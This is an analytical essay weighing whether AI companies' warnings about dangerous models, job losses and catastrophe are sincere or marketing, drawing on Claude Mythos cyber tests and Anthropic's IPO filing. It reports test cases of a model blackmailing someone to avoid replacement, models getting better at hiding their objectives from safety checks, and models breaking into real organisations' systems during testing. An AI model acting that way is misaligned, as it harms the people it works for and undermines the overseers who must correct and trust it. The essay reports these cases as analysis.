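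The timing fits the marketing explanation. A month after the announcement, OpenAI set up the for-profit company it needed in order to raise large sums, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. The publicity may have helped, although Microsoft presumably considered more than press coverage. The nine months of staged release and outside research look more like sincere concern, since OpenAI had attention within the first week and would have had little reason to continue if that was all it wanted.

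OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, so it lost no revenue by waiting. Waiting cost it so little that the decision can't show whether its fears were sincere. Those fears turned out to be premature, but that doesn't show they were insincere, because nobody had much experience of what people would do with such a model.

In 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API and kept the weights to itself. It gave commercial reasons, including the need to pay for research, and a safety reason: it could cut off customers who misused the model. Because withholding the weights was now also how the company made money, outsiders could no longer infer its motive from the decision alone. Most leading American developers still sell access to their best models without releasing the weights.

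### Claude Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped release GPT-2, later helped found Anthropic. On April 7, 2026, they faced a similar choice at a company with a great deal to sell. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did publish a 244-page report on the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published such a report for a model it was not selling.

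Eleven launch partners received access, including Amazon, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6.

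Outsiders could check many of the claims about the model's abilities. Anthropic described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. The developers of both had already fixed them. For many flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint. A hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the details come out, anyone can confirm that Anthropic knew them in April, so bluffing would have risked public embarrassment.

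#### What outsiders found

The most careful early test came from the British government's AI Security Institute. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated takeover of a company network. The institute tested a newer version a month later, and Shah (2026) reports the results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Software developers got more varied results.

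| Test | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking puzzles | Solved 73% of the time; no model could solve any before April 2025 | Each puzzle tests a skill in isolation |
| 32-step attack on a company network, about 20 hours' work for a person | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts in April and 6 of 10 in May; Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps to Mythos's 22 in April | No active defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms |
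| Attack on a simulated industrial system | Not completed in April; 3 of 10 in May | The April failures came in the ordinary office part of the network |
| Search of the Firefox browser | 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in one release | Mozilla was collaborating with Anthropic |
| Search of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data | One low-severity vulnerability | Developers had already searched the code with other AI tools |

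The curl result gave sceptics their best evidence. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that Mythos found notably more advanced problems than earlier tools had. OffSeq's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* instead attributes the result to curl's unusually strong security. Earlier AI tools had found more problems in curl, but they searched it first, and the flaws that had since been fixed were no longer there for Mythos to find.

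Stenberg was right that Mythos did little for curl, but curl is one well-maintained program, and the results from Firefox and the British tests are evidence against his conclusion about the model as a whole. The institute said only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. On this evidence, Anthropic's central claim was true.

Within about five weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also substantially exceeded the institute's forecast for cyber capabilities, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (2026). The institute had already shortened its estimate of those capabilities' doubling time from eight months to 4.7. Anthropic therefore had some reason to urge defenders to act quickly, but its lead over OpenAI was fairly small.

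#### What the warning was worth

A company's warning can be true and still help sell its product. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*). A week later Willison (2026) passed on the writer Drew Breunig's observation that the model got further in the British tests when the testers spent more on running it. Defenders would therefore have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. An attempt in the British tests could use 100 million tokens, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at the prices Anthropic set for participants. If a warning leads security teams to run hundreds of such searches, the company that sells the tokens earns a lot of money.

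The partners were also attractive customers. Large banks and technology companies used Anthropic's best model for free and would then pay a premium price for it. The $100 million in credits equaled a little over one day of Anthropic's revenue at the time, and it cost Anthropic less than that because the company did not pay retail prices for its own computing.

If the warning was a sales campaign, though, its effect is hard to find in the company's revenue. Annualised revenue was $14 billion in February, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Surpasses $30 Billion as Enterprise Demand Accelerates* (2026). On April 6, the day before the announcement, Anthropic (2026) put it above $30 billion, and Willison (2026) records that it passed $47 billion in May. Revenue therefore grew by about 54% a month before the announcement and, if it passed $47 billion in the middle of May,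 by about 41% a month afterwards. Depending on the exact day, the later rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 71%, so the announcement may have given revenue a modest boost, but probably not a dramatic one.

Anthropic was not selling Mythos to most customers, so any boost in April or May had to come from sales of its other models. The release of Fable 5 in June was a better test. ForkLog (2026) describes Fable 5 as built on the same foundation as the new Mythos 5 but with more safety restrictions. If the warning had created a lot of pent-up demand, growth should have been very strong in the third quarter, but it slowed to 45%. Competition from OpenAI and customers' complaints about data retention may have hidden some of the demand.

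The cost of the restriction is also uncertain. Anthropic kept its best model from most customers for about two months while its revenue was growing faster than almost any company's ever has, which could easily have cost it billions of dollars. However, the company was short of computing capacity and had just signed its largest contract so far to keep up with demand. Chips that served Mythos could not serve other models, so Anthropic may have been unable to sell much more that spring whatever it released. The delay is therefore a weaker costly signal than it looks, though still a much stronger one than GPT-2's.

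The timing doesn't show which explanation is right here either. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Mythos first became public by accident, through a misconfigured publishing system. The leaked text, a draft blog post, already warned of models that could outpace defenders. The leak shows that Anthropic didn't choose the first moment of publicity, but a draft blog post isn't evidence of what staff said in private. Anthropic formally announced Mythos the day after the revenue figures and about seven weeks before it announced a $65 billion funding round.

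Anthropic's choice of audience fits sincere concern better than marketing. It briefed US officials and gave the model to people who could repair the software, and by June it had extended access to about 150 more organisations. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it expected many others to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, which would be an odd thing to tell customers if it wanted to look unique. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic played the danger down in its prospectus for investors and tried to sound like a normal company, whereas the simplest version of the marketing explanation predicts that it would play the danger up.

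Unlike ordinary advertising, advertising a model's dangers may also persuade officials to restrict it. According to the update log in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable to customers, and the company restored it to some American organisations only after the government approved. A company that cared only about sales might have chosen a warning less likely to concern national security agencies.

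The Mythos release seems to have both responded to a real danger and suited Anthropic's business. The model found 271 vulnerabilities in a major browser, so "primarily marketing" is the wrong description of it. Anthropic gave up something, though less than the headlines suggested, and gained prestige whose value nobody has measured.

### Do buyers and investors reward safety?

The most direct evidence that safety attracts business is a 2024 survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, of 600 people who make technology decisions at American companies. As reasons for switching to a different model, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. Menlo combined safety with security in one answer, so a buyer who chose it may have been thinking of passwords and customer records. Menlo also asked people for their reasons instead of observing what they bought, and it is a large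 investor in Anthropic.

Microsoft, which sells tools for governing AI and managing its risks, sponsored a similar survey by the research firm IDC. More than 30% of respondents said that a lack of such tools was the biggest barrier to using AI more widely. Over 75% of those who used such tools said the tools had helped with things like privacy, customer experience and reputation. The answers concern how customers manage their own use of AI, so we can learn little from them about whether customers would choose a developer that does more to prevent a catastrophe.

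Spending data don't depend on what people say in surveys. Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses, can see which AI companies its customers pay. In March 2026 the Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in response to the company's refusal over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's sales to Ramp's customers rose anyway, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s latest feud with the Trump admin may actually help it* (2026). Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, expected that a later dispute, over Mythos, would help Anthropic's sales if it affected them at all.

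The refusal clearly didn't ruin the company, but the data aren't enough to establish that it attracted customers. Anthropic's revenue was already rising very quickly, mainly because programmers liked its models, and the dispute also kept the company in the news for weeks. To isolate the refusal's effect, a researcher would need similar customers who had not heard about the dispute, and there were probably few of those.

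Professional investors seem to care about safety mostly when it affects something else. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, gave Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 before the share sale. Revenue quality made up 25% of the score; capital efficiency, governance and the durability of its competitive advantage made up 20% each; and independence in computing made up 15%. Safety was not a category, so protecting the public would earn no credit in itself, though a good reputation could raise the marks for revenue or competitive advantage and a scandal could lower them.

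None of these sources is good enough to show whether buyers or investors reward safety claims. A convincing study could ask purchasing managers to choose between AI products that vary randomly in price, performance, data security and independent safety grades. With enough choices, researchers could estimate how much more managers would pay for a better grade. Using real contracts would be better still, as would separating safeguards that protect the buyer from those that protect everyone else.

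One episode from 2026 suggests that the difference matters. Anthropic wanted to keep records of how customers used its most capable models so that it could catch misuse, but many businesses insist on zero data retention, meaning that the developer stores nothing. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a compromise that Anthropic had worked out with more than 100 customers, in which the records would be kept in cloud storage that the customer controls. Customers had resisted the monitoring even though it partly protects them, since it can reveal that a thief is using their stolen passwords. Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention, giving up some of its ability to investigate misuse in order to keep their business.

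## Why do companies warn of job losses from their own products?

A warning about job losses is more likely than other warnings to double as advertising. Developers want to prevent misuse and loss of control, but an employer may buy a model because it can do a junior accountant's work. A developer that predicts mass unemployment is also telling employers that its product could save them much of their wage bill.

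### The forecasts

In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025), Dario Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He thought companies and officials were playing this down, and said AI producers have "a duty to be honest about what's coming", as Quartz reported. The numbers seem to be his own judgement, not the output of a published model.

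Amodei has changed his emphasis several times since (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he was more optimistic, and said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10% and get about ten times as much done. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper increases its total use. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that lasting job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology". By late November, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported his warning that AI could replace "some" entry-level office jobs, although that may be the reporter's wording.

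These statements can be reconciled, because people can be busier than ever while AI does 90% of their job, then lose the job when AI learns to do the rest. Amodei says in a note to the June essay that AI may advance too quickly for the usual adjustments to work. Still, someone who heard only the May version would have been much less worried.

Sam Altman has changed his position more. OpenAI's workforce plan of October 2025 said that "some jobs will disappear" (OpenAI (2025)). In May 2026 he told a bank's conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). He had tried letting an AI answer his messages and found that people cared about dealing with a person. In October he was still saying that AI would upend jobs,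 but that young people who start businesses could benefit (Fore (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*).

Demis Hassabis of Google said in January 2026 that he expected AI to start affecting junior jobs and internships that year. Mustafa Suleyman runs the AI division of Microsoft, which sells AI assistants to offices. He told the *Financial Times* a month after Hassabis's comments that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office workers within 12 to 18 months.

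Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, thinks the claim that AI destroys jobs is backwards. In 凤凰网's *奥特曼承认：高估了AI抢饭碗！黄仁勋：失业论完全搞反了* (2026), he distinguishes a job from its tasks. AI reads more and more scans, yet by his figures the number of radiologists has risen about 20% in the past few years, because hospitals had long queues of patients and can now treat more of them. His argument works only where such a backlog exists, since an employer with a fixed amount of work would need fewer people.

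Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's effect on jobs. Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher, predicted in November that nearly everyone could become permanently unemployable (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become* (2026)). Four months earlier, Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, had written that AI was not having a significant effect on the American labour market.

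| Person | Forecast | When we could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs gone; unemployment of 10–20% | By May 2030 |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | Most office tasks fully automated | By August 2027 |
| Altman, May 2026 | No "jobs apocalypse" | No date given |
| McCrory, July 2026 | AI will not make unemployment noticeably higher in a year | July 2027 |
| Lin, November 2026 | Superhuman AI by the end of 2027, then near-universal unemployability | End of 2027 for the AI; no clear date for the unemployment |

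### The labour market so far

McCrory examined whether unemployment had risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs. It should have if AI were already replacing people on a large scale, but it had not. Overall unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, and there was roughly one job opening for each unemployed person.

This is good evidence against a collapse, but the comparison could easily miss the people Amodei was talking about. The official US survey records unemployed people under their last occupation, so a graduate who has never had a job would probably not count in either group. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used payroll records instead, and found in August 2025 that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Anthropic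 (2026) cites this study in its policy framework as a sign that entry-level workers are already affected.

Job advertisements don't show the same damage. Researchers at the University of Maryland and the data company LinkUp studied 155 million American advertisements posted since 2018 and found no sign by the end of 2025 that AI had reduced hiring across the economy. The share aimed at new graduates had risen from 11.7% in late 2022 to 12.6%. However, not every advertisement leads to a hire, and the figure covers all occupations, so growth in nursing could hide a fall in accounting.

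Goldman Sachs estimates that AI eliminated a net 16,000 American jobs a month over the past year, with young and entry-level workers taking most of the losses, according to *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. That is about 190,000 jobs a year, or roughly 0.1% of a labour force of about 170 million. To reach even the bottom of Amodei's range, another 10 million or so people would have to become unemployed, which would take about 50 years at Goldman's rate. If the annual loss doubled every year, it would take a little under five. That is later than he predicted, but not by much, so the low job losses of 2026 don't rule out something close to his forecast.

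Evidence from individual employers is harder to interpret. The Miami Herald reported that companies cited AI as the reason for nearly 55,000 American layoffs in 2025, and that the largest technology firms were hiring almost 50% fewer new graduates than before the pandemic. But a chief executive would usually rather blame AI than weak sales, and technology firms had also hired far too many people in 2021. The payment company Ramp and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs followed about 22,000 American firms and found that total staff numbers grew by 10.2% at those spending more than $30 per employee a month on AI. This shows that heavy use of AI and rapid hiring can go together, but not that AI caused the growth, since growing firms have more money for new software.

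So far, the evidence on jobs overall favors Altman and Huang. Amodei may be right about entry-level workers, but the evidence on them conflicts.

### What the companies measure

Since early 2025, Anthropic has published its Economic Index, which tracks how people in different occupations and industries use Claude. OpenAI has gone beyond usage and tried to estimate the risk to jobs. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond 2026) sorts 921 American occupations by how much of the work AI can do, whether the job needs a person, and how much more customers would buy if the price fell. By this method, 18% of jobs, or about 27 million, are at relatively high risk of automation in the short term. Another 24% may shrink as the work changes, 12% may grow, and 46% will probably change less for now.

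Richmond's question about prices matters because the effect on jobs depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of work by 10%, and the price falls by the same percentage. If customers then buy 15% more, employment rises by 3.5% (1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035). If they buy only 4% more, it falls by 6.4%. Software might be an example of the first case and school teaching of the second.

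However, OpenAI estimated these responses with its own model, GPT-5.4, rather than measuring them directly. It also used the model to decide which jobs need a person. For teachers, the model's estimates of how strongly demand responds to price ranged from 0.3 to 0.45, while a study of teachers in Wisconsin found 0.72. Richmond says the categories are not forecasts of job losses, and the 18% is best taken as a rough guide to where to look first.

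Other OpenAI research describes AI as expanding what workers can do. *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) examined more than 800,000 messages from American users and found that 16.8% of the work-related ones concerned tasks from another occupation, such as a salesperson analysing customer data. OpenAI presents this as good for the salesperson. It may be less good for the analyst who used to do that work, but the messages alone can't show what happened to the analyst.

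OpenAI also surveyed 5,060 people and found that those in the jobs most at risk were no more worried about losing them than most other workers, but they did want more say over how their employers use AI (OpenAI, *AI at Work, Spring 2026*, 2026).

Usage data also has commercial value, since it shows a developer which professions to sell to next, but it can still be accurate. Its main weakness is that each company sees only its own customers' prompts, and can't see how many people those customers employ or what they pay them. Anthropic concedes that one company's data is incomplete, and wants the law to require AI companies, including itself, to report how customers use their models and what happens to workers.

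### Who would pay?

OpenAI published its main economic proposals in April 2026, and Anthropic followed in June. Anthropic's proposals depend on the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the company wants to prepare with measures such as investment accounts for every American and insurance that tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and support rules that slow the replacement of workers. If the rate rose above any historical peak, it would consider a basic income and new taxes, although it says it is not ready to advocate specific policies for that case.

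OpenAI's list includes a public wealth fund, higher capital gains taxes for top earners, and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2026) reports that the list also includes a four-day week without a pay cut and incentives for firms to keep and retrain staff.

| Proposal | Proposed by | Who would pay | Likely effect on AI sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits, wage insurance, training grants | Anthropic | Taxpayers | Little or none |
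| Investment accounts or a public wealth fund | Both | Taxpayers, perhaps with shares from AI companies | Little or none |
| Incentives to keep and retrain staff | Both | Taxpayers | Could raise them, because Anthropic's version rewards employers that adopt AI without layoffs |
| Four-day week at full pay | OpenAI | Employers | Could raise them, if employers use AI to make up the lost day |
| Higher capital gains tax | OpenAI; Anthropic as a possibility | Investors | Little |
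| Corporate tax on AI earnings | OpenAI | Companies that profit from AI | Little |
| Levy on AI use or revenue | Anthropic, as a possibility | Developers and their customers | Would reduce them |
| Rules that slow the replacement of workers | Anthropic, at about 10% unemployment | Employers and developers | Would reduce them |

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies of this kind into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. The companies offer plenty of buffers but hardly any brakes. Anthropic's one definite brake would apply only once unemployment had reached 10%, the bottom of Amodei's forecast, with about 10 million more people out of work. Anthropic insists that such rules must bind every firm, since one that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others. That is a fair point and probably explains why no safety framework has an unemployment threshold, but it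 doesn't explain why the rules should wait until 10%. Amodei has since said that employment risks could limit how fast the United States deploys AI, though he opposes a unilateral pause by the US industry (EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*).

Some proposals would cost the companies making them less than they seem to. OpenAI's losses exceed its revenue, so it might not owe a tax on profits for years, while Alphabet would have to pay immediately. A levy on each token would apply to OpenAI immediately, but its reported proposals don't include one.

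The companies also spend some of their own money. Anthropic committed $200 million to research on AI's economic effects, according to WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*. That was about a day and a half of its revenue at the time, but it is a large sum for economic research. OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its own API, and received more than 400 responses to its ideas (OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026)).

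Teaching workers to use AI can promote the products that make the training necessary. OpenAI plans to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030, in partnership with Walmart, and Quartz (2025) observes that this also promotes OpenAI's technology. OpenAI wants governments to treat access to AI as a basic need, like literacy or electricity. If governments paid for that access, OpenAI's sales would go up. Workers may still benefit from the training, as they did from learning to use spreadsheets.

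### Forecast, sales pitch or policy campaign?

The warnings can be read as a sales pitch, because an investor who believes Amodei's forecast has a good reason to buy shares in Anthropic. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology study found that AI can already do work worth up to $1.2 trillion a year in American wages, according to the Miami Herald. If developers collected a tenth of that, they would take in $120 billion a year, about the current combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI.

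But reassurance can be good for business too. Huang sells more chips if employers think AI will help them grow, and a manager can introduce Claude more easily to staff who don't expect it to replace them. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) reports that Altman softened his forecast when OpenAI was about to file for a share sale, and that Business Insider connected the industry's change of tone to such sales. The weak evidence for mass layoffs explains the change at least as well. Amodei's tone became harsher again in June, even though Anthropic was preparing its own sale. Alarm and reassurance can both attract money, so we can't infer an executive's motive from which one they choose.

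There is some evidence that Amodei believes what he says. *Amodei Video Games for AI Job Losses* (Thakker, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that in internal messages at OpenAI, he had suggested immersive video games for people whose jobs AI had taken. He left OpenAI around the end of 2020, so if this second-hand account is right, he was privately worried about job losses before he had a product to sell. Anthropic has also let McCrory publish findings that undercut its chief executive, which a company using fear to sell its products would be unlikely to do. The forecast could still be wrong, because a sincere person can be much too confident about dates.

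Amodei more or less states the political motive himself. In his June essay he describes a "remarkable public backlash" against unregulated AI, calls it part of a window of opportunity for new policy, and wants to turn public concern into constructive solutions before it becomes anger and violence. He rejects the view that AI merely needs better marketing, because he thinks people are right to be worried. An honest forecaster would also want to influence policy early, so a political motive doesn't rule out a sincere warning. His first warning came a year before the policy package, which is some reason to think he was worried before he had a political strategy.

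The proposals fit the political reading better than the forecasts do. A company that wanted to calm the public at little expense to itself would favour measures that others pay for and that don't reduce its sales, and most of the measures on both lists are of this kind. Fortune (2026) reports that some critics go further and see OpenAI's paper as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Anthropic's list fits the political reading less well because it includes a levy on AI use and rules on pace, although it reserves both for when unemployment is very high.

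Amodei's warnings are probably sincere, though self-interest seems to have had more influence on the remedies. Altman's motives are hard to judge because his view moved in the same direction as both the evidence and his company's interests.

Internal documents could help show whether Anthropic's leaders believe their forecast of job losses. If the company bases its revenue plans on customers cutting junior staff by half, its leaders believe the forecast enough to budget for it. Otherwise, the public number looks more like rhetoric. Sales presentations would be just as useful. Amodei says Anthropic always does as much as it can to help customers do more with their existing workforce, so its salespeople should not be promising smaller payrolls.

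The companies could also test that claim publicly. With their customers' permission, Anthropic and OpenAI could link spending on their models to payroll records, as Ramp and Revelio did with their own data, and compare each heavy-spending customer with similar firms that began using the models a year later. They would need to commit to publishing the result before seeing it. If the heavy spenders had hired fewer beginners than the later adopters, legislators would have a reason to act long before unemployment reached 10%.

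## What do companies tell investors about danger?

Outsiders rarely see the budgets and sales presentations that would show what an AI company's leaders believe. A prospectus is the closest public substitute, because the company and the people who sign it can lose money if it misleads investors. Before Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, The State of AI pointed out that for five years the company had been able to talk about existential risk with unusually little consequence. Now it had to describe the risks in a document that its officers and directors would sign and four of the world's largest banks would underwrite. The prospectus is good evidence of what has already gone wrong with the company's models, but much weaker evidence of how much its leaders fear a catastrophe.

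### Why risk sections are so long

The risk section of a prospectus covers what could make the shares lose value. Chakravorti traces the modern prospectus to the railway manias, after which companies had to explain the risks investors faced. American rules require companies to disclose material risks, roughly those a reasonable investor would want to know about before buying.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a false statement or a material omission in these documents without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has very few defences, but its directors and banks can escape liability if they show they checked the document carefully. Congress later gave companies some protection for honest forecasts that turn out wrong, but this protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. Courts still take specific warnings into account, so investors have a weaker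 case if the company described the danger in advance.

All this encourages companies to disclose real dangers and to add warnings they don't take very seriously. Suppose a company's lawyers see a 1 in 1,000 chance that leaving out a warning will cost the company $5 billion in court. Adding the warning is then worth $5 million, even if no executive expects what it warns about to happen.

A general warning is therefore weak evidence that a company's leaders are sincere. Suppose that 99% of AI companies whose leaders fear a catastrophe would mention the risk in a prospectus, and so would 90% of those whose leaders don't fear one. An investor who thought there was a 50% chance that the leaders were afraid should raise that to only about 52% after reading the warning.

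To discourage padding, regulators have since 2020 required a short summary from any company whose risk section exceeds 15 pages. But even long risk sections contain some information. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), John Campbell and colleagues found that riskier companies wrote more about risk in their annual reports, and that companies tended to write most about the kind of risk they faced.

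Courts are stricter about events that have already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet for leaving its risk warnings unchanged after it found a flaw that exposed users' data. In 2023 the same court let a similar case proceed against Facebook, which described the misuse of users' data as something that could happen when it already had. The court covers California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, so both companies have good reason to report known incidents as facts.

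People a company has injured can sue too, and a warning that protects the company against its shareholders may help them prove that it knew about the danger. The safest warning for the company is therefore specific enough to satisfy shareholders but too general to help victims. In *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity*, Lucas (2026) predicts that lawyers will cite the filing's language about existential risk in litigation. Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

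### What Anthropic wrote

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is about 69,800 words long, or nearly five hours of reading. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares this with 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker, and 15,600 for Meta, which went public in 2012 as Facebook. The section takes up 93 of the filing's 335 main pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

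Length is a poor guide to danger, though. Quantinuum wrote almost three-quarters as much as Anthropic, even though people don't generally worry that quantum computers will escape human control. Anthropic also had to cover ordinary problems, such as losing key staff, running short of computing capacity and depending on a few large customers.

The sentence that made headlines is 61 words long, less than 0.1% of the section. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it in full. In it, Anthropic writes that people "within our organization", along with other researchers, regulators, policymakers and industry participants, have raised concerns that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't build and run them with appropriate safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say whether it shares this concern as a company, how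 likely it thinks a catastrophe is, or whether its own safeguards are appropriate.

The sentence is accurate as a description of what other people think. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

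Anthropic is more direct about its own models. It tells investors that the most capable ones have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. It calls its safeguards "incomplete" and says people have got around them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also says its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure how well aligned they are. These admissions would make poor advertising, but Anthropic's legal duty to disclose risks explains them about as well as candour does.

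Anthropic tells investors that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways "resembling blackmail", which sounds worse than the research behind it. TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) describes the tests. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's emails. It learned that someone planned to replace it, and it threatened to reveal his affair. In a later test that combined a threat of shutdown with conflicting goals, it used blackmail 96% of the time. The researchers had designed these situations to leave the model few other options, and Anthropic says that its newer models no longer do this in the same tests.

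#### Real systems

Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills recounts that in one case a model found a password and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

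This is some of the most useful information in the risk section, because other people can investigate the events. The organisations have their own records, and investors could sue if Anthropic misdescribed what happened. Its explanation of the models' behaviour is harder to check, especially since it also tells investors that its models are getting better at hiding their objectives. Even if the explanation is right, a model that breaks into a real company while trying to complete a test has caused harm without any hostile aim.

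#### Speed and safety

Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models. It also admits that these models' capabilities may advance faster than it can develop, validate and put in place safety measures for them. According to Carpenter (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, the company says it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. The models increasingly do Anthropic's research, including its safety research, so a flaw in one version of Claude could pass into the next and worsen over several generations.

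In this passage, Anthropic describes recursive self-improvement going wrong, in the cautious language of securities lawyers. It warns investors that it might be unable to deploy its most useful models as a result. Carpenter, a political blogger, mocks this kind of understatement, but the passage is quite specific about how control could fail, and it describes the danger better than the more famous sentence about humanity.

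The filing also warns that the regulation Anthropic supports could limit its products or "slow our growth relative to competitors" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). Anthropic adds that regulators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinising it more closely than less open rivals. If so, its openness has put it at a disadvantage, though it gives no figure. Competition can discourage candour in this way, because a developer that reports an embarrassing test result may attract an investigation that a rival avoids by never running the test.

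Some of the commercial pressure comes from Anthropic's contracts. Mills reports that if the company misses certain payments, other creditors might also be able to declare defaults, demand early repayment and put its access to computing at risk. A long pause could reduce revenue enough for Anthropic to miss one large payment, and it might then lose the computers it needs for its safety research.

#### More than insurers can pay

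Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital worldwide in 2024. If an engineered pandemic were as costly, all of that capital would cover less than a twentieth of the American losses.

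The problems with smaller losses are more surprising. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also promised to cover some losses without limit, and insuring its directors and officers is becoming more expensive. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes a wider withdrawal by insurers. Insurers have money at stake and nothing to gain by making AI sound powerful, so their reluctance is useful independent evidence. But it doesn't show that they expect a catastrophe, because they also avoid risks they can't price.

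### What Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere

Anthropic's leaders and senior researchers have described many of the same dangers in interviews, essays and online posts, usually in much stronger terms.

| Subject | In the prospectus | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10% within the decade |
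| AI acting on its own | It could do harm at scale; no date given | Dario Amodei warned in September that AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet within 6 to 12 months |
| Keeping models aligned | The company's ability to measure alignment may decline | Hubinger says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence |
| Slowing down | Rules the company supports could slow its growth | Amodei wants governments to set speed limits |

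Responding to the resignation of the researcher Jacob Coxon, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger leads the team responsible for the problem, but an investor reading the prospectus could not tell whether the worried people "within our organization" included him or were only a few junior engineers.

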